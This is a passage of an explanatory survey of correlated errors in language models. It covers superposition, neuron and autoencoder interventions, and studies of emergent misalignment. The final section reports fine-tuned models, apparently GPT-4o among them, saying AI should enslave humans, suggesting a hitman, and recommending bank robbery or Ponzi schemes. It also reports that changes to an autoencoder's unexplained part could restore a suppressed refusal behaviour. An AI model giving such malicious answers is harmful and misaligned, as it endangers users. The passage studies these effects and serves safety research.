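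A second comparison partly answers this objection. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with shorter reasoning than usual and those with longer. The longer answers were about as accurate, but much more of their error came from inconsistency. Difficulty can't explain this, because both groups covered the same questions. The comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the inconsistency, since whatever makes a model's answers less stable may also make it reason for longer.

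Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, varying errors made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E but the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore can't correct errors that come from missing knowledge. The small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on estimation questions are an extreme case. Nearly all of their error repeated from answer to answer, so averaging thirty answers hardly helped.

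However, a model can repeat an error for reasons other than missing knowledge. A preference for the letter A produces the same wrong answers repeatedly if the options stay in the same order, and a mistake in the answer key has the same effect. The measure also treats each question separately, so it does not show whether a hundred repeated errors share a cause. In a reply to the post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher distinguished this from whether the errors within one transcript are highly correlated, which the team did not study.

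### Agreement between models

Many studies of correlated errors in language models test whether different models fail on the same question. Kim and colleagues also examined another leaderboard, on which most questions have ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

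Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose among them independently, picking the most tempting one 76% of the time and each of the others 12%. Two wrong models would then agree 61% of the time (0.76² + 2 × 0.12²), about the rate on the first leaderboard. The wording of the questions could therefore account for much of the agreement. A shared preference for certain answer letters could also contribute, though Ali did not test its effect on such figures.

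A study of forecasts has a similar problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

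But the same outcome enters every model's error, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes" and each model ignores the question, forecasting 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each model's error, and the noise contributes 0.04. The errors of any two models would then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts were independent.

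The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The human forecasters on Metaculus did much better on the same questions, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so the models' errors weren't all due to unforeseeable events. The comparison isn't quite even, because people could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only its title and background. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes, but didn't test them.

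Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to those of expert observers. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned, and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in error. They attribute much of the error to common pre-training. That is plausible, but the learning gains are uncertain estimates, and any inaccuracy in them would appear as error in every model's ratings.

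Agreement between models can still help find errors. In Ali's data, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to be right when a large model gave the same answer. When one of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, agreement with two larger models identified the correct one 77% of the time. The consistency of 100 repeated answers from Qwen2.5-7B identified it only 65% of the time. This advantage depended on which two larger models were used, and a typical pair did not do significantly better than the repeated answers.

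None of this identifies the cause of an error. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared image classifiers with each other and with people, using a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two systems agree on an input when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent systems that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of inputs (0.8² + 0.2²). If two systems with the same accuracy agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. The image classifiers were more consistent with each other than people were, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors do not prove similar strategies. Two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same output.

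Agreement between models also doesn't show which questions they fail for the same reason, because it compares the rows of the correctness matrix (models), not the columns (questions). Suppose every model fails the same ten questions and passes all the others. The models agree perfectly, but those ten columns contain only zeros whether the failures come from one missing fact or ten separate causes. Conversely, if one model lacks chemistry knowledge and another lacks legal knowledge, they may never fail the same question, yet each has a group of errors with a shared cause. A more direct test would be to add the missing fact to the prompt and check which errors this fixes that an unrelated fact of the same length does not.

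## Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look inside the model for the cause of a group of errors and check whether changing something there corrects them.

A neuron is one of the thousands of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each input. Networks usually spread each concept over many neurons, and each of those neurons also helps to represent other concepts, so a fault involving one concept usually can't be traced to a single neuron. Researchers call this way of representing concepts distributed encoding, and they call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Errors that involve a polysemantic neuron may concern subjects with nothing obvious in common.

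### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. With only two neurons, the activations are a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Each feature has its own arrow of length 1, and the dot product of this arrow with the activation arrow gives a readout of how strongly the feature is present. Features at right angles don't affect each other's readouts, but the paper has room for only two such directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

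Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term superposition for the storage of more features than there are dimensions. They showed that small networks learn to do this when they have to compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions of the features, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. The result depended on how often the features occurred. When they were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and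 their directions formed a pentagon.

Storing an extra feature lowers the loss on inputs that contain it, but overlapping features interfere, so the presence of one changes the readout of another. Without the ReLU step, the extra interference always outweighs the benefit. The ReLU step removes negative interference, and a negative constant in b can cancel small amounts of positive interference, as long as only one feature is present. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network can store more of them with little harm from interference.

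This invented example uses the pentagon but a simpler detection rule. Five features, A to E, have directions at 72° intervals. Each is either absent (0) or present (1), and the network counts a feature as present if its readout exceeds 0.5. If only A is present, its readout is 1. The readouts for its neighbours B and E are cos 72°, or 0.309, and those for C and D are cos 144°, or −0.809. Only A's readout exceeds 0.5, so the network is right about all five features.

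If B and E are present and A is absent, the network makes three errors:

| Feature | Present? | Contribution from B | Contribution from E | Readout | Counted as present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.618 | yes (wrong) |
| B | yes | 1 | −0.809 | 0.191 | no (wrong) |
| C | no | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 | no |
| D | no | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 | no |
| E | yes | −0.809 | 1 | 0.191 | no (wrong) |

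The false detection of A and the failures to detect B and E all result from the angles between the three directions. The arrows for B and E add up to an arrow of length 0.618 that points exactly along A. The two activations are therefore the same as if A alone were present at reduced strength, and no later layer could use them to tell the two cases apart.

If each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, 92% of inputs contain at most one feature, and the network makes no errors on them. Another 3.6% contain exactly two features that are not neighbours, and each of these inputs produces three errors at once. The pair determines which three concepts fail. A list of errors sorted by concept would show all five failing occasionally but would not show that the geometry links these failures.

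The network has ten weights, two for each direction, and none of them contains the fault. Deleting A's direction would prevent the false detection, but B and E would still read 0.191, and the network could no longer detect A when it was present. Turning B's direction would change its angle to the other four.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features can interfere with each other much less than in a pentagon. Beyond that, Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that how features are arranged depends on the training objective and the data. In language models, some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions, so assigning each feature a single direction is itself a simplification.

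Features may also overlap because the data make it natural for them to share dimensions, as "rock", "paper" and "scissors" might. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference. Errors caused by structural interference would probably involve related concepts, and a person could guess the link. Incidental interference could connect unrelated concepts, such as a snake and a clock.

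### Predicting which objects mislead CLIP

If a real network's neurons have several meanings, someone who knows those meanings should be able to predict odd mistakes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, tried this on CLIP, the network that Domino uses to describe images. CLIP represents images and texts in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose text is most similar.

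The researchers traced each neuron's effect on the output through the later attention heads, which move information between regions of the image. A typical neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and it pushed the output in roughly the same direction each time. Because the network represents text in the same space as its output, the researchers could describe that direction as a weighted sum of words or phrases. For one neuron, the phrases with the largest weights described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity caricature and a bullmastiff. With single words instead of phrases, the list included "yacht" and "cirrus". Many neurons also encoded the same concept.

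Next, the researchers chose pairs of classes, such as dog and deer, and looked for objects that would make CLIP mistake one for the other. They took the 100 neurons that mattered most for telling the two classes apart and found the words that these neurons linked to the wrong class, leaving out its synonyms. A language model wrote scene descriptions that included the right class and some of these words, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The researchers removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. They made 100 pictures for each pair and repeated the experiment three times.

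The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP misclassified. For comparison, the researchers also chose words from 100 random neurons, from the neurons' total effects on the output, and from a list of words that CLIP considers similar to the wrong class.

| Picture shows → CLIP answers | Random neurons | Total effects | Similar words | Effects through attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
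| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The chosen objects raised the error rate for every pair. The researchers had picked them from the network's internals before seeing any mistakes, which makes this stronger evidence than an explanation found by looking at errors afterwards, as with the clock hands. However, the effect is small. CLIP classified at least 77% of the pictures correctly in every case, and for birds and frogs the advantage over similar words (8.0 compared with 5.0) is within the variation between the three repetitions.

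The comparison also uses different pictures, which may differ in more than the objects they contain. Heatmaps of the misclassified examples support the intended explanation, since they show that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer. Erasing such an object and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged would test the explanation more directly.

### Bible verses and the number 9.11

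Transluce, a research organization, applied a similar idea to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in the model. They fine-tuned a second language model to write the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce then built Monitor, a tool that uses these descriptions to show which concepts are active while Llama answers a question.

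In its 2024 report on Monitor, Transluce investigated why a language model claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.8. The active neurons included some for dates and some for Bible verses, and in both settings 9.11 does come later, since September 11 follows September 8 and verse 9:11 follows verse 9:8. When Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model answered correctly, and its accuracy on a wider set of number comparisons improved. Some of the model's arithmetic errors therefore seemed to share a cause unrelated to arithmetic.

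The same mistake can also be explained without neurons that respond to Bible verses. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to the way models split text into tokens. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model may compare 11 with 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the mistake depends on the format of the question. The same model wrongly chose 9.11 over 9.8 when the question had a "Q:" and "A:" layout, but answered correctly when the prompt was plain text ending in "Answer:". Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain version into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the mistake. Copying from layer 9 or 11 had no such effect.

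Parts of this study are hard to rely on. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials per format, but the model was set to always output its most probable word, so the trials amount to one observation repeated 1,000 times. Sandoval also writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads in the layer, but in a later section that any eight of the even-numbered heads are enough. The repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair of numbers that produced the mistake.

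The model made no mistakes in either format on three other pairs that Sandoval tested. Verse 8:12 follows verse 8:7, August 12 follows August 7, and 12 is greater than 7, so the accounts based on verses, dates and tokens all predict that the model will choose 8.12 over 8.7, but it answered correctly. The three accounts also predict a mistake for 3.4 and 3.25, which the model also got right. Each account may describe something that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but whether the model gives that answer must also depend on something else.

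If a model only slightly prefers the wrong answer, many unrelated changes could correct it, so a repair made by switching off certain neurons may not show that those neurons caused the error. A good control is to switch off an equal number of other active neurons and see how often that also corrects the answer.

Errors in number comparison can also share a much simpler cause, a preference for one answer position. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on pairs of numbers in different notations, after one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number regardless of the values, much as Llama-3.2-1B preferred the letter A in Ali's exam. The best open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached only 70% accuracy. GPT-4.1 exceeded 92% and made most of its errors when the two numbers were close.

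### When other components compensate

Ablation means switching off a component of a network to see how the output changes. Researchers can set the component's activation to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs or its value on another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these as different doses of the same intervention, because they change the activation by different amounts depending on the prompt.

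The five-feature example shows how ablation can mislead when neurons are polysemantic. If A points along the horizontal axis, the first neuron contains the horizontal coordinate of every direction. Setting that neuron to zero on the input with B and E reduces all five readouts to zero. This removes the false detection of A, but the network still misses B and E. The network also can no longer detect A when it is present, and when B is the only feature present, the readout for C is now 0.559, so C is wrongly counted as present. An experimenter who checked only the false detection of A would conclude that the first neuron had caused it.

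The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component did not contribute when it did. When researchers ablate one part of a network, later parts often change their behaviour in a way that restores some of the original output, which is called self-repair. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right answer by 2 points, and one neuron adds 3 points to the wrong answer's score. Removing the neuron should put the right answer ahead. But if a later component responds by adding 2.5 points to the wrong answer, the wrong answer still leads by 1.5, and the neuron appears to contribute only half a point.

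Gandelsman and colleagues found this in CLIP. In an ordinary ablation, they replaced the outputs of all the neurons in one layer with their averages and let the rest of the network adjust, and accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. Removing only the neurons' contributions through later attention heads, which left nothing able to compensate, reduced accuracy to 29.6%, so the ordinary ablation had concealed much of the neurons' effect.

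Some of the compensation comes from components that seem to do nothing until they are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that tests of single components in an intact network can fail to distinguish these backups from irrelevant parts. Its method removes the main components, then ablates each remaining one and ranks them by how much their effect has grown. On a task where GPT-2 must work out which of two people receives something, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had identified. It also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

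*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes the process in a model with 410 million parameters, whose retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As the experimenters removed ten of these heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more. Part of the repair also came from other heads that normally suppress copying, which weakened until they had almost stopped suppressing it by the tenth removal. The backup heads did not respond when the experimenters cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads, so they must respond to an indirect effect of the removal.

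If a wrong answer persists after a component is ablated, the component may have had no part in the error, or another component may have taken over from it. A corrected answer is stronger evidence that the component contributed, but the measured effect also includes every change that removing it causes later in the network.

### One wrong sign

Mathematical mistakes are a cleaner example than 9.11 because a single token can determine whether a long answer is right. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one minus sign. The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration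 by parts.

Replaying each solution up to the sign showed which sign each layer favoured. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the task, the preference for the sign the model wrote peaked in the last quarter of the network. Correct signs mostly showed the same pattern, and the same layers produced both correct and incorrect signs.

In Qwen2.5-72B, two of those layers pushed towards a minus regardless of which sign the model was about to write. A third layer pushed the other way, and the model made an error when that push was too weak. On integration by parts, Qwen wrote a minus at all 111 places examined, whether or not it was correct. A standing preference for minus is therefore a plausible shared cause of many of this model's sign errors. Llama-3.3-70B had no such preference in its main layer, which strengthened whichever sign was already ahead.

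Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a single direction, associated with the minus sign, from the models' activations. In Llama, this turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs on integration by parts into plus signs. Random directions of the same size had no such effect, so the direction does influence the sign. But the same edit also turned correct minus signs into incorrect plus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. By the definition used here, the direction is not a specific cause of the errors, because it contributes to both correct and incorrect minus signs.

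The edit worked much less well in Phi-4, although the sign was just as easy to locate there. Across all the models and tasks, it reversed between 4% and 93% of errors. Phi-4 wrote the sign redundantly in about 15 layers, and the raw score of the written sign was typically 17.8 points higher than that of the alternative, which corresponds to odds of more than 50 million to one. Researchers who studied only Phi-4 might have concluded that the direction was irrelevant to its errors.

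### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix several concepts, researchers can look for a better set of components. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. For activations a, it calculates a strength fⱼ for each feature j, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations as

a ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ + c

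where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and c is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features at once. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to describe a layer of 512 neurons with more than 4,000 features, which were usually easier to interpret than the neurons.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the five-feature example might recover all five directions, which would be an improvement on two polysemantic neurons. But it would not reveal the cause of the three errors. When B and E are present, the activations are identical to those for a weak A, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish the two cases. If it is trained to use fewer features, it will decode both as A.

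Real autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) held selected features at values that suppressed a behaviour, then searched for small changes elsewhere in the activations that would restore it. They often succeeded while the selected features stayed close to their suppressed values. When the behaviour was refusing a request, the restoring changes came mainly from the unexplained part, and the autoencoder's other features contributed little. Switching off a feature may therefore correct an error temporarily without removing its cause.

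The network alone does not determine which features an autoencoder learns. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) cite earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different features. They also cite evidence that instructions in a prompt can change a model's behaviour more effectively than adjusting such features.

### Steering with a feature the model does not use

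Researchers often test a feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the activations and observing how behaviour changes. Che and Li examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question names a person, film or place the model doesn't know. Under strong steering, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. This result seems to show how the model decides whether it knows enough to answer.

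But the steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share of declined answers by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the much higher value from steering raised the share by 12 points. A large enough push can evidently affect behaviour through routes the model doesn't ordinarily use.

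A fairer test swaps the feature's natural values between matched questions. Installation copies the value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li divide each effect by the natural difference in behaviour between the two kinds of question, so a value of 1 means the swap accounts for the whole difference. They also test single directions computed from average activations for known and unknown names, and a set of 147 features that a small model uses to match verbs with singular or plural subjects.

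| What Che and Li swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| 147 features for singular and plural (Pythia-70M) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average direction for unknown names (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Average direction for unknown names (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Published "unknown name" feature (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Published "known name" feature (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The features for singular and plural show that the tests can succeed and that a group of features can explain nearly all of a behaviour, but the published features for names explain little of it. In Llama, the natural difference was about 45 points. Copying in the direction's value produced about 40 of those points, but removing it eliminated only about 3. The direction can therefore produce the behaviour, though the model hardly depends on it at that token. Che and Li caution that self-repair could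 be hiding some of the dependence.

Their results also depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the network. For singular and plural, the procedure that matched the requested feature values far more precisely reproduced only 0.80 of the natural difference, while the other reproduced 0.95. Later layers take the activations as input, not the autoencoder's description of them, and the two procedures changed those activations differently.

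The same swap would be a useful test of the Bible-verse neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers the question about 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one format and wrongly in another, so the neurons' values can be swapped between the two prompts. If the neurons cause the mistake, copying their values from the failing prompt into the successful one should produce it, and copying them the other way should correct it. Switching the neurons off, by contrast, sets them to a value they may never take when the model compares numbers.

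## Training on one narrow fault that produces faults elsewhere

In research on emergent misalignment, experimenters create the cause themselves, whereas with 9.11 and the minus signs, researchers began with an error and looked for its cause. The experimenters fine-tune a language model on examples that all have one kind of fault, such as insecure code, and then count its misaligned answers to questions about other topics. In these studies, "misaligned" means harmful or malicious, so most of the faults are not factual errors.

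### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original experiment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for code, and the reply contained a security hole with no comment or warning. For example, one user asked for a function that copies a file, and the function also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

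The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. A second model scored each answer for harm and for coherence. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

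Three control experiments narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code for a user who did not ask for it | yes |
| Secure code for the same tasks | no |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | no, though the model then obeys such requests |
| The same insecure code for a user who asked for it, for instance to teach a class | no |

In the last and most informative control, the model trained on the same faulty code, but the requests included a legitimate reason for it. The bad answers elsewhere largely disappeared, so insecure code alone does not cause them. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the replies imply, since someone who hands faulty code to an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious.

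Even this well-established cause would produce only a weak correlation between errors. Suppose researchers ask the same two questions of many models, half trained on insecure code and half on secure code. If the insecure-code models answer each question badly 20% of the time and the others never do, 10% of the answers to each question are bad. Both answers are bad in 2% of cases, compared with 1% if the errors were independent, so the correlation is 0.11. Within one fine-tuned model, the correlation would be zero, as in Ali's repeated exams.

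### Wrong advice in one field

Training on wrong advice has a stronger effect than training on insecure code, and wrong advice is closer to the ordinary errors in the earlier cases, since insecure code looks like sabotage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, covered eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each field and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

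Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Many of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and models trained on them gave more absurd replies. The researchers counted absurd replies as incoherent and replaced them with new ones.

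Misalignment can appear even when only part of the training data is wrong. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, though insecure code had to make up 75%. The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, without wrong answers written by someone else. They rewarded it for its own wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may be drawing on something already present in the model.

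Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) created three similar datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Most later attempts to find the cause inside the model use at least one of the three.

### Features that grew during fine-tuning

To find out why fine-tuning on wrong answers in one area causes misalignment elsewhere, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then added each of these features in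 turn to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten caused especially strong misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

The most effective feature was called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its average activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

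The researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including reckless and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars would strengthen such a character, because doing so makes that advice more probable. The stronger character would also make bad advice about money and marriage more probable. On this account, the narrow and broad faults share a cause that existed before fine-tuning and became stronger during it.

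The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature can produce misalignment. But as with Che and Li's feature for unknown names, they don't show how much of the behaviour normally depends on it. Subtracting a large multiple of the direction doesn't show this, because it can do more than cancel the increase that fine-tuning caused.

The other features also complicate the idea of a single cause. Several concern sarcasm, and one concerns understatement. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to strengthen the understatement feature. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

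Training on correct data from another field may suppress a model's broad misalignment without removing the original narrow fault. OpenAI's researchers took the model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on correct data for 35 steps, with four examples each. Secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

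Such repairs can look more effective than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on a difference in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### A direction that transfers between models

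Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a single direction instead of a set of autoencoder features. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they took the difference between average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. If d is this direction, scaled to length 1, and a is a list of activations, ablating the direction replaces a with

a′ = a − (a·d)d

This removes the part of the activations that lies along d and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

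*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that ablating the direction at every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced it to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. When the researchers calculated a separate direction for each model, the directions were similar, with a cosine above 0.8 in all but four layers (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated).

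All of these models were fine-tuned versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, so they shared most of their weights from the start. The results show that different kinds of narrow training can change one model in nearly the same way, but not that two models with different pre-training would have the same direction.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to particular components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

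| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement removed about three quarters of the misalignment from the financial and sports versions but only about 40% from the medical one, without making the answers less coherent. The comparison with random heads shows that undoing just any part of the fine-tuning would not have had the same effect. In another test, the researchers copied the outputs of the three common heads from one version into another. On average, the copied outputs had 59% to 119% as much effect on the receiving version's preference for misaligned answers as its own heads did. But the evidence comes from one small model and only nine test questions,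 and all three training sets consist of bad advice.

Nadaf tested whether the cause exists before fine-tuning. The original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same replies twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four fields, including code, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced them 27.7% of the time. Removing the shared directions throughout that fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

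This result is weaker evidence for a single pre-existing cause than it looks, because the model without these directions also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all, leaving nothing to spread. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of it at that stage with a direction taken from a misaligned model, so fine-tuning may also create or strengthen directions that Nadaf's method does not find.

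### When the effect is weak or absent

Most of GPT-4o's answers remained normal even after training on insecure code. The 20% rate applies to eight questions that the researchers had selected, and Nadaf notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Some of the bad answers may not be examples of broad misalignment. One of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice is only repeating its narrow fault when it answers that question badly.

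The effect also varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models trained on insecure code. Both were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters.

Nadaf could not reproduce the result of the most important control at a smaller scale. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. When the same code was framed as educational, the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%. The reversal may mean little at such low rates, but the result does not support the idea that the code's implied intent causes the misalignment in this model.

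Harmless training data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In two of these experiments, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers were misaligned, about the same share as other researchers had found after training on some deliberately harmful datasets. Misalignment therefore does not always require harmful intent in the training data, unless odd preferences suggest a disagreeable character.

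The form of a question also affects how much misalignment appears. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers if they had to answer in Python, including some models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences that an earlier copy had written when instructed to be "evil and misaligned". The training data left out the instruction but often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the researchers phrased their questions like the number tasks.

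### One direction or several

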